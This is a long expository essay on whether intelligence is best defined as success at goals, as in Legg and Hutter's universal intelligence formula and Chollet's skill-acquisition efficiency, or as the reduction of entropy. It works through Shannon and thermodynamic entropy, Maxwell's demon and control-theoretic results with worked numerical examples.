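# Is intelligence the achievement of desired outcomes or the reduction of entropy?

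## The two answers and what entropy means

Researchers have no agreed definition of intelligence. Two proposed definitions differ over whether anyone has to name a goal before calling a system intelligent. The goal-success view defines intelligence as the ability to bring about outcomes that someone wants or rewards. The entropy-reduction view defines it as the ability to make a disordered or uncertain situation more ordered, whatever the order is for. Entropy is, roughly, a measure of how many possibilities a situation leaves open, and much of the dispute depends on which possibilities people are counting.

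In *What Is Artificial Intelligence?* (2007), the computer scientist John McCarthy defined intelligence as "the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world". The word "computational" presumably excludes strength, money and luck, which also help people get what they want. He answered "Not yet" to the question of whether there is a solid definition that doesn't depend on human intelligence, because researchers could not characterise in general which computational procedures to call intelligent. In an earlier note, *Defining intelligence* (1983), he called the search for a definition "not very fruitful" for AI, which needs to identify separate mechanisms, such as pattern matching and logical inference, and analyse each of them. Others kept looking for a definition. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, like McCarthy, defined intelligence in terms of goals, as success at achieving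 them across many environments.

In *The Computational Theory of Intelligence*, Daniel Kovach (2014) instead says that every intelligent agent reduces "the randomness in its environment in some meaningful way". *Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity* (2025) likewise proposes that intelligence is equivalent to lowering a system's internal entropy. Yudkowsky and Grognor also call intelligence a matter of order and not of chaos in their wiki entry *Lawful Intelligence*, but they mean that thinking follows laws, even when it is creative. A thinker can follow those laws without making the world more orderly.

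The link between life, control and falling entropy is older than any of these texts. *From Artificial Intelligence to Active Inference* (2025) recounts the physicist Erwin Schrödinger's view that organisms stay alive by drawing order from their surroundings. Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, saw life and intelligence as local resistance to rising entropy, according to the You On AI Encyclopedia's *Entropy* entry.

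### Shannon entropy

Claude Shannon (1948), in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, wanted a measure of how uncertain someone is about an event when they know only the probabilities of its possible results. He set three requirements. The measure should vary continuously with the probabilities. Among equally likely results, a larger number of results should mean more uncertainty. And breaking one choice into two successive choices should leave the total unchanged, provided that one weights the later choice by how often it arises. He proved that only one formula meets all three, up to the choice of unit:

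H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the probability of result i. With logarithms to base 2, the unit is the bit.

Suppose that an object is equally likely to be in any of eight boxes. Each probability is 1/8, the logarithm of 1/8 to base 2 is −3, and the eight terms of 3/8 add up to 3 bits. This is the number of yes-or-no questions needed to find the object, because each question can halve the number of boxes that remain. Once someone knows which box holds it, one probability is 1, the others are 0, and the entropy is 0 bits. Uneven odds give an entropy between 0 and 3 bits. If the chances are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/16 for four of the boxes and 1/64 for each of the other four, the entropy is 2 bits, which is the average number of questions needed when asking about the most likely boxes first.

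The entropy formula depends only on probabilities. An object that is certainly in box 5 has the same entropy as one that is certainly in box 2, even if the object would be damaged in box 2. An entropy-reduction definition therefore doesn't need a list of goals, but it also can't distinguish useful results from useless ones without an added rule. Kovach implies such a rule with the phrase "in some meaningful way" but doesn't state it.

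### Thermodynamic entropy and open systems

In physics the same expression appears with a constant in front: S = −k_B Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ. Here pᵢ is the probability of a microstate, one exact arrangement of a system's particles and their motions, and k_B is Boltzmann's constant, about 1.4 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. If W microstates are equally likely, the expression simplifies to k_B ln W. Kovach explains the connection in terms of missing information. Someone who knows only a gas's bulk properties, such as its temperature and pressure, would need more Shannon information to identify its microstate, and the thermodynamic entropy is proportional to the amount needed.

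The two quantities are still not interchangeable. Koun Shirai (2026), in *Information, order, complexity, and entropy in materials including biological systems*, stresses that thermodynamics ties entropy to energy through the relation ∂S/∂U = 1/T, where U is a system's internal energy and T its absolute temperature. Shannon's measure has no equivalent of temperature. One can calculate the Shannon entropy of boxes, letters or football results, and it can change without any flow of heat.

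Under the second law of thermodynamics, the entropy of an isolated macroscopic system can increase but will not decrease (Timberlake, 2010, *The Statistical Interpretation of Entropy*). An open system, which exchanges energy, matter or information with its surroundings, can lose entropy as long as the surroundings gain at least as much. For example, a gram of water gives off about 334 joules as it freezes at 273 kelvin, so its entropy drops by 334/273, or 1.22 joules per kelvin. If the air above it is at 263 kelvin, the same heat raises the air's entropy by 334/263, or 1.27 joules per kelvin, so the total entropy rises.

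Many writers describe entropy as disorder, which works well for a gas and badly for much else. Dan Styer's *Entropy as Disorder* (2019) gives the example of a bottle of Italian salad dressing that has stood still for a while. Its entropy is at a maximum, yet the oil sits neatly on top of the vinegar. Smashed ice in a bowl looks messier than the water it melts into, but the water has higher entropy. Styer has also shown hundreds of people, including physicists, two patterns of 169 squares scattered over 1,225 sites and asked which one came from the larger pool of possible patterns. Most picked the smooth, even one. His program had made that pattern under an extra rule that no two squares could be neighbours, so its pool was smaller. Without that rule, chance tends to produce clumpy patterns like the other one, in which people see dogs and starships. In his *Addendum to "Entropy as Disorder"*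 (2023), he suggests "freedom" as a better analogy, as in a club whose lax rules leave its members many ways to behave.

Frank Lambert (1999), in *Shuffled Cards, Messy Desks, and Disorderly Dorm Rooms*, argues that shuffling cards doesn't change their thermodynamic entropy, because it opens no new energy states to their molecules. The entropy rises in the dealer's muscles instead. James Oliver, in *Entropy ≠ Disorder*, applies Boltzmann's formula to the 52! possible orders of a deck and gets about 156 k_B. The disagreement hardly matters here, because 156 k_B is about 2 × 10⁻²¹ joules per kelvin, more than 10²⁰ times smaller than the entropy change when one gram of water freezes. Shuffling does raise the Shannon entropy of the order of the cards, from 0 bits for a new deck in its known factory order to about 226 bits for a thoroughly shuffled one.

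### Outcome entropy and path entropy

Anyone who claims that intelligence lowers or raises entropy has to say which probabilities go into the formula. Some authors use the probabilities of where a process will end, while others use the probabilities of what could happen next.

Outcome entropy is the Shannon entropy of where a process ends up, taken over its possible starting points and disturbances. In *The role of the observer in goal-directed behavior*, Inés Samengo (2017) bases her account of goals on this kind of reduction in entropy. Skilled players bring a football into the net from anywhere in the stadium. Replication takes loose nucleotides, the building blocks of DNA, from anywhere in a cell and puts them into one particular sequence. In both cases, many starting states lead to few final ones, so the entropy falls. Samengo would not say that a car drives itself because it once got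 from one place to another. It would have to do so from arbitrary starting points and in varying traffic. She adds that only an open system can reduce its entropy this way, because the laws of physics are reversible and information about the starting point cannot vanish. That information has to leave the system, as it does in the carbon dioxide, water and heat that an animal cell gives off.

Path entropy is the Shannon entropy of the possible futures that lead on from the present state. Wissner-Gross and Freer (2013), in *Causal Entropic Forces*, define a physical version of it:

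S_c = −k_B ∫ Pr(path | present state) ln Pr(path | present state)

The integral runs over every path the system could follow from its present state during a fixed time τ, called the horizon. The value is high when many different futures are about equally likely, and low when only a few are possible. They propose that adaptive behaviour might arise in systems that act to maximise this value.

Outcome entropy and path entropy can move in opposite directions. For example, suppose a building has eight dead-end rooms, each with a single door onto a central hall. A walker is equally likely to start in any room, so its starting position has 3 bits of entropy. It always goes to the hall, so the outcome entropy is 0 bits. But the path entropy, measured one random step ahead, rises from 0 bits in a room, which has one exit, to 3 bits in the hall, which has eight. The walk can therefore be correctly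 described as lowering or raising entropy, depending on which entropy is meant.

Much of the apparent contradiction in the literature comes from using "entropy" for different quantities. Kovach describes Wissner-Gross as holding that agents maximise the entropy of their environment, and says his own work reaches a similar result through minimisation. But in Kovach's mathematics, it is the entropy of a learner's outputs that falls. An input may at first lead to any of several outputs, and as learning proceeds one output takes all the probability. He expects the entropy of the rest of the world to rise, by analogy with the second law of thermodynamics. Neither entropy measures the futures open to the learner. *Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity* distinguishes the quantities more carefully. It argues that as living things grow more complex, the entropy of their parts can rise while the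 Shannon entropy of what they observe falls, because a more elaborate nervous system represents its environment more accurately.

### Three test cases

In a simulation by Wissner-Gross and Freer, a computed force pushes a cart with a hanging pole towards states with higher path entropy. The cart swings the pole up and keeps it upright, although nobody gave it that task. Wissner-Gross told Live Science, in *Physicist Proposes New Way To Think About Intelligence*, that his approach needs no "explicit specification of a goal". If so, the cart seems to have nothing to succeed at on the goal-success view, however skilful it looks. A defender of that view could answer that keeping futures open is itself a goal, which the programmers chose when they wrote the force. The entropy-reduction view seems to fit the cart better if the pole ends up near vertical from many different starting positions, because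 its outcome entropy is then low, even though the force works by increasing path entropy.

A dealer shuffles a deck to put it in an order that no player can predict, and succeeds. On the goal-success view, this is clearly a success, though a modest one. On the entropy-reduction view, it looks like the reverse of intelligence, since the entropy of the card order has risen from 0 bits to about 226. A defender of that view could reply by describing the result only as "fair" or "not fair". Decks that arrive in different states, some stacked and some not, then all end up fair, so outcome entropy has fallen. But anyone who chooses that description has already decided that fairness is what counts.

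When a pond freezes, the water gives up heat to the night air, and its entropy falls by 1.22 joules per kelvin for every gram. This means its molecules can be arranged in far fewer ways than before. If intelligence is the reduction of entropy, the pond seems to qualify as intelligent. Boris Djordjevic (2026), in *Intelligence as Useful Structure*, treats this kind of case as the central problem for definitions based on order, because crystals, hurricanes and flames all build or maintain local order, and hardly anyone would call them intelligent. Kovach's view need not count the pond as intelligent, because he holds that lowering entropy locally is necessary for intelligence but not sufficient. The goal-success view seems to exclude the pond because it has no goal. However, Samengo argues that an observer can ascribe a goal to any process that reduces entropy, and the pond's goal would be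 to turn into ice.

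## Intelligence as success at goals across many environments

If an observer can ascribe a goal even to a freezing pond, the goal-success view needs a rule about which goals count. In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) avoid this problem by supplying the goals from outside, as rewards. They define intelligence as an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", which they arrived at by comparing psychologists' definitions and keeping the features most shared. They then turned this definition into a formula, which is probably the most precise version of the goal-success view.

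### The formula

In their model, an agent and an environment take turns. The agent sends an action, and the environment returns an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. In one of their examples, a player guesses how many of two tossed 50-cent coins will land heads, and keeps both coins after a correct guess. The guess is the action, the fallen coins are the observation and the dollar is the reward. With fair coins, the best policy is always to guess one head, which is right half the time. If the coins are biased, an intelligent player will eventually notice and change its guess.

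The score of an agent π is:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ)

Here μ is an environment, and the sum runs over every environment whose probabilities a computer could calculate. V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in μ. Legg and Hutter include only environments whose total reward cannot exceed 1. Otherwise they would need a discount rate, which sets how much later rewards count relative to earlier ones, and each rate would give a different measure of intelligence.

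K(μ), the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment, is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it on a chosen reference machine, a computer that can run any program. Each extra bit halves the environment's weight. The weights cannot all be equal, because there are infinitely many environments. Legg and Hutter give simple environments more weight because intelligent reasoners also prefer simple hypotheses. For example, someone who has to continue 2, 4, 6, 8 will answer 10, even though the polynomial 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 fits the same four numbers and gives 58 next.

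Because of this weighting, an agent can be intelligent and still fail. Legg and Hutter imagine a questioner who points to twenty $10 notes, one after another, and asks "Yes or No?" A player who answers yes gets the note, but the questioner will shoot anyone who says yes to the thirteenth. A sensible player has seen the pattern by then, says yes and dies. A less intelligent player who misses the pattern may say no and survive. Games in which yes always wins the note have shorter programs than games with a hidden exception, so the sensible player should still score higher over all such games.

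The goal enters the formula through the reward. Every agent has the same narrow goal of collecting reward, but different environments reward different things. Ordinary chess and a version that rewards the loser are separate environments, although the pieces move identically in both. In *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2006) concede that a separate goal system between agent and environment would be more accurate, but they include it in the environment for simplicity. They don't let the agent control it because a perfect agent could then give itself the maximum reward forever.

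The sum includes every goal that a program can express, so nobody has to choose just one, but someone still has to choose how much weight each goal gets.

### An example with two environments

Suppose there are only two environments, a maze with a K of 2 and a card game with a K of 5. (Real environments would need much longer programs.) The maze has a weight of 2⁻², or 1/4, and the card game 2⁻⁵, or 1/32. Agent A earns 0.9 in the maze and 0.1 in the card game, while agent B earns 0.5 and 1.0.

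- A scores 0.9/4 + 0.1/32, or about 0.228.
- B scores 0.5/4 + 1.0/32, or about 0.156.

A wins, although B collected more reward in total. Suppose someone picks another reference machine, whose programming language has a short command for dealing cards and none for building walls. The card game might then have a K of 2 and the maze a K of 5.

| Reference machine | Weight of maze | Weight of card game | Score of A | Score of B |
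|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1/4 | 1/32 | 0.228 | 0.156 |
| Second | 1/32 | 1/4 | 0.053 | 0.266 |

B now wins easily, although neither agent has changed. Switching machines can change K by only a limited number of bits, because a translation program can convert one machine's programs to run on the other. However, K is in the exponent, so changing it by three bits multiplies or divides a weight by eight.

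Legg and Hutter knew about this weakness but expected it to matter little for highly intelligent agents, as long as the reference machine was simple. In 2006 they warned that changing the machine could significantly affect the scores of simple agents, but in 2007 they wrote that the ranking of their own simple examples wasn't very sensitive to natural choices of machine.

### Bad priors

The weights also serve as a prior, the probability an agent assigns to each environment before it has seen anything. Hutter's theoretical agent, AIXI, always takes the action with the highest expected reward under such a prior. No computer could run AIXI exactly, but it gets the highest possible score if the agent and the formula use the same reference machine. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) examines what happens when the machines differ.

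They construct what they call a dogmatic prior. For any rule of behaviour that a computer can follow, such as "do nothing", this prior gives a very large weight to an environment that seems normal while the agent obeys the rule but never gives any reward once the agent breaks it. An AIXI with this prior will obey as long as it expects more than some tiny amount of reward from doing so. It never finds out that the punishment isn't real, because an obedient agent makes the same observations either way. For example, if the task is to predict a string of bits and the rule gets every third bit right, AIXI will get a third of them right, fewer than the half it could expect from guessing at random.

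If the formula uses an ordinary reference machine, a dogmatic AIXI can score arbitrarily close to the minimum. Leike and Hutter then get the same result by keeping AIXI unchanged and changing the formula to disadvantage it. For instance, they could put a weight of 0.999 on an environment in which AIXI's first action leads to zero reward forever and any other first action leads to the maximum. AIXI would then score at most 0.001, and any agent that starts differently would score at least 0.999. With another choice of reference machine, doing nothing is almost the most intelligent policy. They conclude that the measure is "entirely subjective".

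Leike and Hutter accept that such machines are unnatural, but they knew of no satisfactory definition of a natural one. One could require short translation programs between the chosen machine and some standard machine, but someone would still have to choose the standard. The length limit would also have to be strict, because if AIXI obeys whenever it expects more than 0.001, the dogmatic machine needs at most 10 extra bits to run the ordinary machine's programs.

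The formula is therefore exact once someone chooses a reference machine, but the choice can affect how two agents compare.

### The case for the definition

With ordinary reference machines, the formula seems to rank simple agents sensibly. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess, earns a lot of reward in one fairly complex environment and little anywhere else, so its score is very low. Legg and Hutter compare it with a crude learner that keeps a table of what it saw, what it did and what reward followed. This learner repeats its most rewarding action 90% of the time and acts at random otherwise. It would lose to Deep Blue at chess, but it can exploit simple patterns almost anywhere, so it scores higher. A version that remembers two steps scores higher still, and so does one that also plans two steps ahead. On a playground slide where climbing earns no reward, resting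 earns a little and sliding down earns sixteen times as much as resting, only the planner will deliberately climb.

The definition also applies to people, flies and robots, because it refers only to the signals an agent receives and sends. It treats a strong body or a large fortune as part of the environment, so every agent in that environment starts with the same body or fortune. Legg and Hutter deliberately leave out efficiency. If a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a human, they argue, nobody would call it more intelligent than a human just because its brain is smaller.

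The formula doesn't need human judges, unlike the Turing test, in which people try to tell a machine from a human in conversation. The formula's main practical drawback is that no program can compute K in general. Researchers could estimate a score by testing agents in randomly generated environments, using a measure of complexity that also counts running time. José Hernández-Orallo's C-Test did something similar with letter sequences such as a, d, g, j, and Legg and Hutter report that it gave reasonable results for people. But the C-Test involves no actions, so it covers only prediction and pattern-finding.

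### Able but unwilling

A bright child bored by matrix puzzles, in which one picks the shape that completes a pattern, may tick answers at random. The child will score low, but few people would conclude that the child is unintelligent. Legg and Hutter answer that if an agent has no desire to use its intelligence, that intelligence is "unobservable" and has no practical consequence. This answer seems hasty, since a tester could offer the child a prize and might then observe the ability.

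A remark by Leike and Hutter leads to a harder case, an agent that tries to collect as little reward as possible. This agent gets the lowest possible score, but that is as difficult as getting the highest, because replacing every reward r with 1 − r would make the same agent a maximiser. The formula therefore puts two equally capable agents at opposite ends of the scale. It seems to measure ability together with willingness to pursue the reward on offer.

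Some researchers would accept that combination. Ma and Narayanan (2026), in *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment*, list motivation as one of four properties that intelligence requires, along with prediction, a grasp of cause and effect, and learning from experience. They argue that a system that only predicts doesn't rank states as good or bad, so it has nothing to aim for. They don't require the motive to come from within, and they allow that a program that only follows instructions, without caring about anything, could be intelligent. This doesn't settle the child's case, because the child has plenty of motives but no interest in this test.

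A related problem is that this definition guarantees that intelligence is beneficial, at least on average. If customers prefer a trader who is provably too simple to cheat them, he may earn more than a cleverer rival. If enough environments were like this, the formula would rank him as more intelligent. One could instead define intelligence by processes such as planning and abstraction, and test whether they lead to success. But someone would have to list the right processes, and the list might fit humans better than anything else.

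### Tasks with no obvious reward

Ng (2025), in *On the Definition of Intelligence*, objects that some intelligent behaviour, such as that of programs that generate pictures, has no well-defined environment, goal or reward. Ng proposes that intelligence is the ability to take examples of a concept and produce more of them. To test a program that draws in the style of the Japanese animation company Studio Ghibli, one would mix its pictures with real ones and see whether judges can tell them apart. The judges, which Ng calls "distinguishers", can be people or programs, and each scores every item between 0 and 1. The program counts as intelligent for that concept, within a tolerance ε, if no distinguisher's overall scores for the two sets differ by more than ε.

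Ng's definition covers cases that people don't usually describe in terms of reward. Pigeons trained for 15 to 30 days could classify images of breast tissue as cancerous or not with up to 95% accuracy, and Ng counts this as intelligence limited to one concept. But a defender of Legg and Hutter can treat the judges' verdict as a reward, which makes drawing Ghibli pictures one more environment. Ng, in turn, treats their definition as a special case in which the concept is "behaviour that earns the most reward" and the reward signal acts as the distinguisher. Ng's definition doesn't require a goal but does require judges, so the two definitions seem closer than the objection suggests.

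### Skill from unlimited practice

Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, argues that skill at a task is poor evidence of intelligence, because developers can produce it by supplying enough built-in knowledge or training data. His example is a lookup table that finds the stored situation most similar to the current one and returns the action stored with it. With enough stored situations, such a table could master any video game, but it would fail in situations unlike the stored ones. OpenAI Five, a program for the video game Dota 2, trained on 45,000 years of play and beat top human players. Within days of its opening to the public, players who weren't champions found ways to beat it reliably.

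Chollet therefore defines intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency. A system is more intelligent if it gains more skill over a range of tasks from the same experience and built-in knowledge. Tasks count for more the more they differ from what the system and its developers have met before. On this definition, Deep Blue's chess is evidence of its engineers' intelligence, and Chollet writes that the program itself is no more intelligent than the ink and paper of a written proof.

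Legg and Hutter can accept part of this. An agent that learns slowly misses rewards, so their formula already favours fast learners. But it doesn't lower an agent's score for built-in knowledge. Leike and Hutter prove that a lookup table of AIXI's actions over a long enough opening period could score almost as well as AIXI, since later rewards hardly count in their version of the formula. Such tables don't trouble Legg and Hutter. Replying to the philosopher Ned Block, who imagined a machine (often called Blockhead) that converses by looking up stored replies, they write that they "simply do not care" how an agent gets its results if it succeeds widely enough.

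Both positions are coherent in principle. The formula includes every computable environment, so an agent with a high score cannot fail on any large class of simple tasks. A real test can include only a finite number of tasks, and developers may prepare for them. Chollet's correction therefore matters more for testing intelligence than for defining it. *On the Measure of Intelligence* makes a similar argument.

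In this 2024 dialogue, one speaker doubts that everything people mean by intelligence reduces to skill-acquisition efficiency, but accepts that this efficiency is a sign of intelligence.

Chollet's definition still depends on goals, because skill means doing well at some task. He thinks a valid measure of intelligence makes sense only relative to human values, so he would test machines on the range of tasks that humans can face. This avoids the search for a natural reference machine but makes the measure less universal.

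### Knowing what to do

One can also object that deciding what is right to do comes before the ability to do it. People rarely have one fixed final goal, and often act more like common-law judges, who decide new cases by following earlier ones. On this account, intelligence means applying good past examples to new situations, and an agent that only maximises a given reward skips the hardest part, which is deciding what is right to do.

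Legg and Hutter have a partial reply, which is that their agents aren't told the goal and have to infer it from their rewards. But whoever wrote the environment already decided what to reward, so the agent is only discovering an existing standard. The account based on examples has the same gap, because somebody has to decide which examples were good.

### Definitions without a goal

Several recent proposals leave out the goal and measure a capacity. Choi's *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) defines "intelligence density" as the logarithm of the number of independent outputs a system can produce, divided by the length of its full description in bits. Outputs are independent if knowing one doesn't help to predict another. A multiplication table for single digits has 100 entries of about 7 bits each, so its density is log₂ 100 divided by 700, or about 0.01. Larger tables have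 lower densities. A multiplication program stays the same length however large the numbers get, so its density grows without limit, and Choi says it "knows" multiplication. A Blockhead lookup table for 100-word conversations would have a density of about 10⁻⁴⁰⁰, whereas Legg and Hutter's formula could give a big enough lookup table a high score.

Choi's ratio contains no goal or reward. But a program that multiplies two numbers and then adds 1 has about as many independent outputs as a correct multiplication program and is only slightly longer, so its density is nearly the same. Telling which program knows multiplication requires knowing the right answers. Choi adds this standard by requiring a system that knows a domain to produce correct outputs, and limits the claims about meaning to domains "where correctness is specifiable".

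Djordjevic adds a standard more directly by defining intelligence as a capacity to acquire, compress and use "useful internal structure" with limited resources. A large random table has many states but doesn't qualify. Structure is useful if it improves prediction, control or robustness, and control presumably has to be directed at something.

*Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) shows what can go wrong without such a standard. The paper is about human power, but its result applies to any score that counts influence and ignores goals. In its example, a board of seven switches gives no ability to achieve any of four candidate goals. Over three steps, the switches allow 8³, or 512, different sequences, which is 9 bits of influence. The alternative offers log₂ 13, or about 3.7 bits, so the capacity score is about 5.3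 bits higher for the switchboard. With more switches or more steps, the margin can grow without limit.

A capacity can therefore be described by counting outputs or possible influences, without a standard for correct answers. But this count doesn't distinguish correct multiplication from multiplication with an error, or useful control from idle switching. Calling the capacity intelligence seems to require a further rule about which outputs qualify.

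Prediction may come closest to an exception, because forecasts can be checked against events. Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, compares six definitions: IQ scores, complex problem-solving, reward maximisation, adaptation to an environment, learning efficiency and prediction. Chen judges how closely each resembles the ordinary concept and how exact, scientifically fruitful and simple it is. These four criteria come from the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, who thought that a definition of this kind can be more or less satisfactory but not true or false. Prediction does well on explanatory power and ease of testing, but Chen finds that it doesn't adequately explain how predictions lead to action or benefit. Chen therefore defines intelligence as the ability to predict accurately and to benefit from the predictions. What counts as a benefit again depends on what is good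 for the system.

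## Intelligence as the narrowing of possible outcomes

On the entropy-reduction view, an observer measures how uncertain the outcome was before and after a system acted. This seems to avoid the question of what is good for the system, but the view's supporters disagree about which outcomes to count, and most of them bring in some standard of success.

### Learning and life as falling entropy

In Kovach's model, the entropy of a learner's outputs falls. For example, a program that labels photographs might at first give a picture of a cat any of four labels with equal probability (2 bits of entropy) and later always give it the same label (0 bits).

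The entropy would also reach zero if the program always gave the cat the same wrong label. Kovach excludes this by separately requiring each output to converge to "the intended element", and he measures the remaining distance with an error function. In his proof, the entropy falls because the errors vanish, so the fall is a by-product of reaching a target. He also warns that an arbitrary but consistent mapping could meet his conditions, and that this would be mere memorisation.

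His demonstrations also need extra rules. In one, a program searches for the lowest-entropy grouping of 300 data points, and gets 8.3% of them wrong after 10,000 rounds. It has to avoid trivial answers, such as a group with only one member. In another, a simulated walker on a hilly surface tries to maximise the entropy of the heights it has visited, so it tends to visit all heights equally often. Kovach says this illustrates his claim that intelligence lowers entropy locally and raises it globally. But the entropy being raised is that of the walker's record of its own positions, which seems local.

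In *The Nature of Intelligence*, Barco Jie You (2023) describes intelligence as a series of processes that lower a system's entropy by connecting separate sets of data. Suppose there are eight equally common animals, each with one English name and one Chinese name. For someone who knows of no connection among the animals, the English names and the Chinese names, the three sets together have 9 bits of entropy, 3 for each. Once that person has learned both languages, identifying the animal also determines both names, so only 3 bits remain.

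You applies the same idea to chemistry and counts the formation of water from hydrogen and oxygen as an intelligent process because water has less entropy than the two gases. You also concludes that the total entropy of the universe stays constant, because intelligent processes undo what spontaneous ones do. This contradicts the second law. When 18 grams of liquid water form at room temperature, the entropy of the ingredients falls by about 163 joules per kelvin, but the heat they give off raises the entropy of the surroundings by about 959. The example also doesn't fit You's theory that intelligent processes consume energy, because hydrogen releases energy when it burns.

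In *Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity*, Zeki Doruk Erden uses the free energy principle, a theory in which organisms survive by keeping their observations predictable. Free energy here is never smaller than the entropy of the organism's model of its observations, so keeping free energy low also keeps that entropy low. An organism can keep free energy low by revising its model to fit what it observes, or by acting so that its observations fit the model. It also looks for observations that will improve the model later. Erden thinks an agent that does all of this is plausibly intelligent and suggests, more speculatively, that evolution might be intelligent too.

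One objection is that an animal in a dark, silent cave would have very predictable observations until it starved. The theory can address this by treating the animal's needs as prior expectations in its model. An animal that expects to be well fed is "surprised" by hunger and looks for food. However, these expectations then function as a goal.

### From many starting states to few

Samengo makes the stronger claim that goal-directed behaviour and falling entropy always occur together. She first argues that reaching a goal from many starting points lowers outcome entropy. The goal can include several final states. For example, a footballer can put the ball anywhere between the posts, and an occasional own goal barely changes the entropy. If the ball is equally likely to start in any of the 7,140 one-metre squares of a standard pitch and to end in any of the seven squares in front of the goal,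 the entropy falls from 12.8 bits to 2.8.

She then argues in the other direction. Once an observer has checked that a system takes a broad set of starting states to a narrow set of final states, the observer can name the narrow set as the system's goal. Nobody has to want the result, and the system doesn't need a mind. Samengo accepts that even a trivial fall in entropy would be enough.

*Defining optimization* raises a related worry that an observer could label whatever outcome a system happened to produce as its target. Samengo's condition rules out the crudest version of this, because one run doesn't show what would happen from other starting points. But the observer still has to choose which starting points to consider, and that choice can change the result. For example, a train can reach the same terminus from any station on its line, but not from a field.

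If Samengo is right, the same events count as achievements on both the goal-success view and the entropy-reduction view. But her argument is about having a goal, not about being intelligent, so it wouldn't show how much intelligence an achievement takes.

### Maxwell's demon and the boundary

Samengo's main example is Maxwell's demon, an imaginary creature that James Clerk Maxwell invented to test the second law of thermodynamics. A gas fills two chambers with a small door between them. The demon opens the door when a molecule approaches from the right and closes it when one approaches from the left, so all the gas eventually ends up in the left chamber. With 100 molecules, the entropy of their left-right positions falls from 100 bits to 0. Someone who watches only the gas will see it shrink into the left chamber from any starting arrangement. On Samengo's account, this observer can say that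 the gas "wants" to shrink.

But information about the starting point cannot vanish. The demon's memory now holds the 100 bits as a record of where the molecules came from. The physicist Charles Bennett showed that storing this record need not use any energy if the memory starts blank. If the observer counts the demon as part of the system, the entropy stays constant and there is no goal to ascribe.

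The demon's memory will eventually fill up and need erasing. By Rolf Landauer's principle, erasing one bit releases at least k_BT ln 2 of heat, where T is the temperature of the surroundings. (Samengo leaves out the factor ln 2.) At 300 kelvin this is about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so erasing 100 bits releases at least 2.9 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules. The heat carries the entropy into the surroundings.

The same applies to computation. An AND gate outputs 1 only if both its inputs are 1, so an output of 0 could have come from any of three pairs of inputs. Edward Fredkin showed that a machine that never loses information can still compute AND, as long as it has extra "garbage" variables to hold the information the output leaves out. An observer who ignores these variables will see the entropy fall.

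Whether a system has a goal therefore depends on where the observer draws its boundary. Samengo says that plants grow because people count what comes up each spring as the plant and leave out the dirt that remains each autumn. She says species likewise improve because people leave out the corpses of the animals that failed. She concludes that "Components know nothing, observers do". *Toward a Physical Theory of Intelligence* (2026) also defines intelligence relative to a chosen boundary, as how efficiently a system turns irreversible information processing into goal-directed work. This definition requires a goal, so it belongs to both families.

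Daniel C, in *Algorithmic thermodynamics and three types of optimization*, argues that entropy shouldn't depend on an observer's beliefs. If the demon has 200 memory cells and has filled 100 of them with patternless data, it has room for 100 more bits, whatever anyone believes about it. He therefore replaces Shannon entropy with the Kolmogorov complexity of the system's actual state, the same shortest-program length that Legg and Hutter use for environments. This length also depends on the choice of reference machine, but he expects the effect to be small for realistic machines. That seems more reasonable here than in Legg and Hutter's formula, where a few bits can reverse a ranking, because an ordinary amount of gas has more than 10²³ bits of entropy.

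However, this reply makes the entropy of each part objective but doesn't settle how to divide the world into parts. Daniel C begins by dividing it into an agent, the subsystem it acts on and the rest of the environment. Entropy that leaves the subsystem can go into the environment as heat or into the agent's memory. It may not have to go anywhere if the agent already has information about the subsystem. For instance, suppose a notebook and a row of switches hold the same random string of eight bits. Someone with the notebook can turn all eight switches off by flipping only the ones it lists as on. The entropy of the switches falls from 8 bits to 0, but the entropy of the notebook and switches together stays at 8 bits, so whether entropy falls depends on whether the notebook is counted as part of the system.

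### Control as entropy reduction

Engineers also measure success by falling entropy. Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, consider a hunter shooting at a passing pheasant, who has to compensate for variation in the bird's angle, the wind, the light and his own posture. They mention three ways to judge the results: whether the outcome is in a set of good outcomes (the shot hits the bird), whether the typical error is small, or whether the entropy of the outcomes is small. They choose entropy, partly because it also works for outcomes that one can classify but not measure, such as the species of fish in a net. They define successful regulation as making the entropy of the outcomes as low as possible.

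Oddly, this definition makes a hunter who always shoots exactly one metre behind the bird a perfect regulator, with an outcome entropy of 0 bits. A hunter who hits nine birds out of ten is a worse regulator, with an entropy of 0.47 bits, counting only hits and misses. Conant and Ashby say that entropy and typical error tend to agree, but they accept that a mathematician could construct cases in which they don't. Using entropy still has some merit, because the first hunter only needs to aim a metre further ahead, while scattered shots have no such simple remedy.

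They also explain why a regulator needs information about the causes of a disturbance. If a cow responded only to its own blood temperature, its blood would have to cool before its body could react, so some variation would always remain. But a cow's skin also senses cold air, so its body can produce more heat before its blood cools. In principle, this kind of regulation can reduce the entropy to zero.

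Their theorem is that the simplest regulator with the lowest possible entropy always responds to a given state of the system with the same action. They call such a regulator a model of the system. *Fixing the good regulator theorem* cites the mathematician John Baez, who doubts that the paper proves what its title claims. One problem is that a regulator that takes the same action in every state also satisfies the theorem, though few people would call it a model of anything.

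Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, worked out how much information is worth to a controller. They compare open-loop control, in which the controller acts without looking at the system, with closed-loop control, in which it measures the system first:

ΔH_closed ≤ ΔH_open + I(X;C)

Here ΔH_closed is the fall in the system's entropy under closed-loop control, and ΔH_open is the largest fall that open-loop control can achieve. I(X;C) is the mutual information between the system's initial state X and the controller's state C, which is the number of bits of information that C contains about X.

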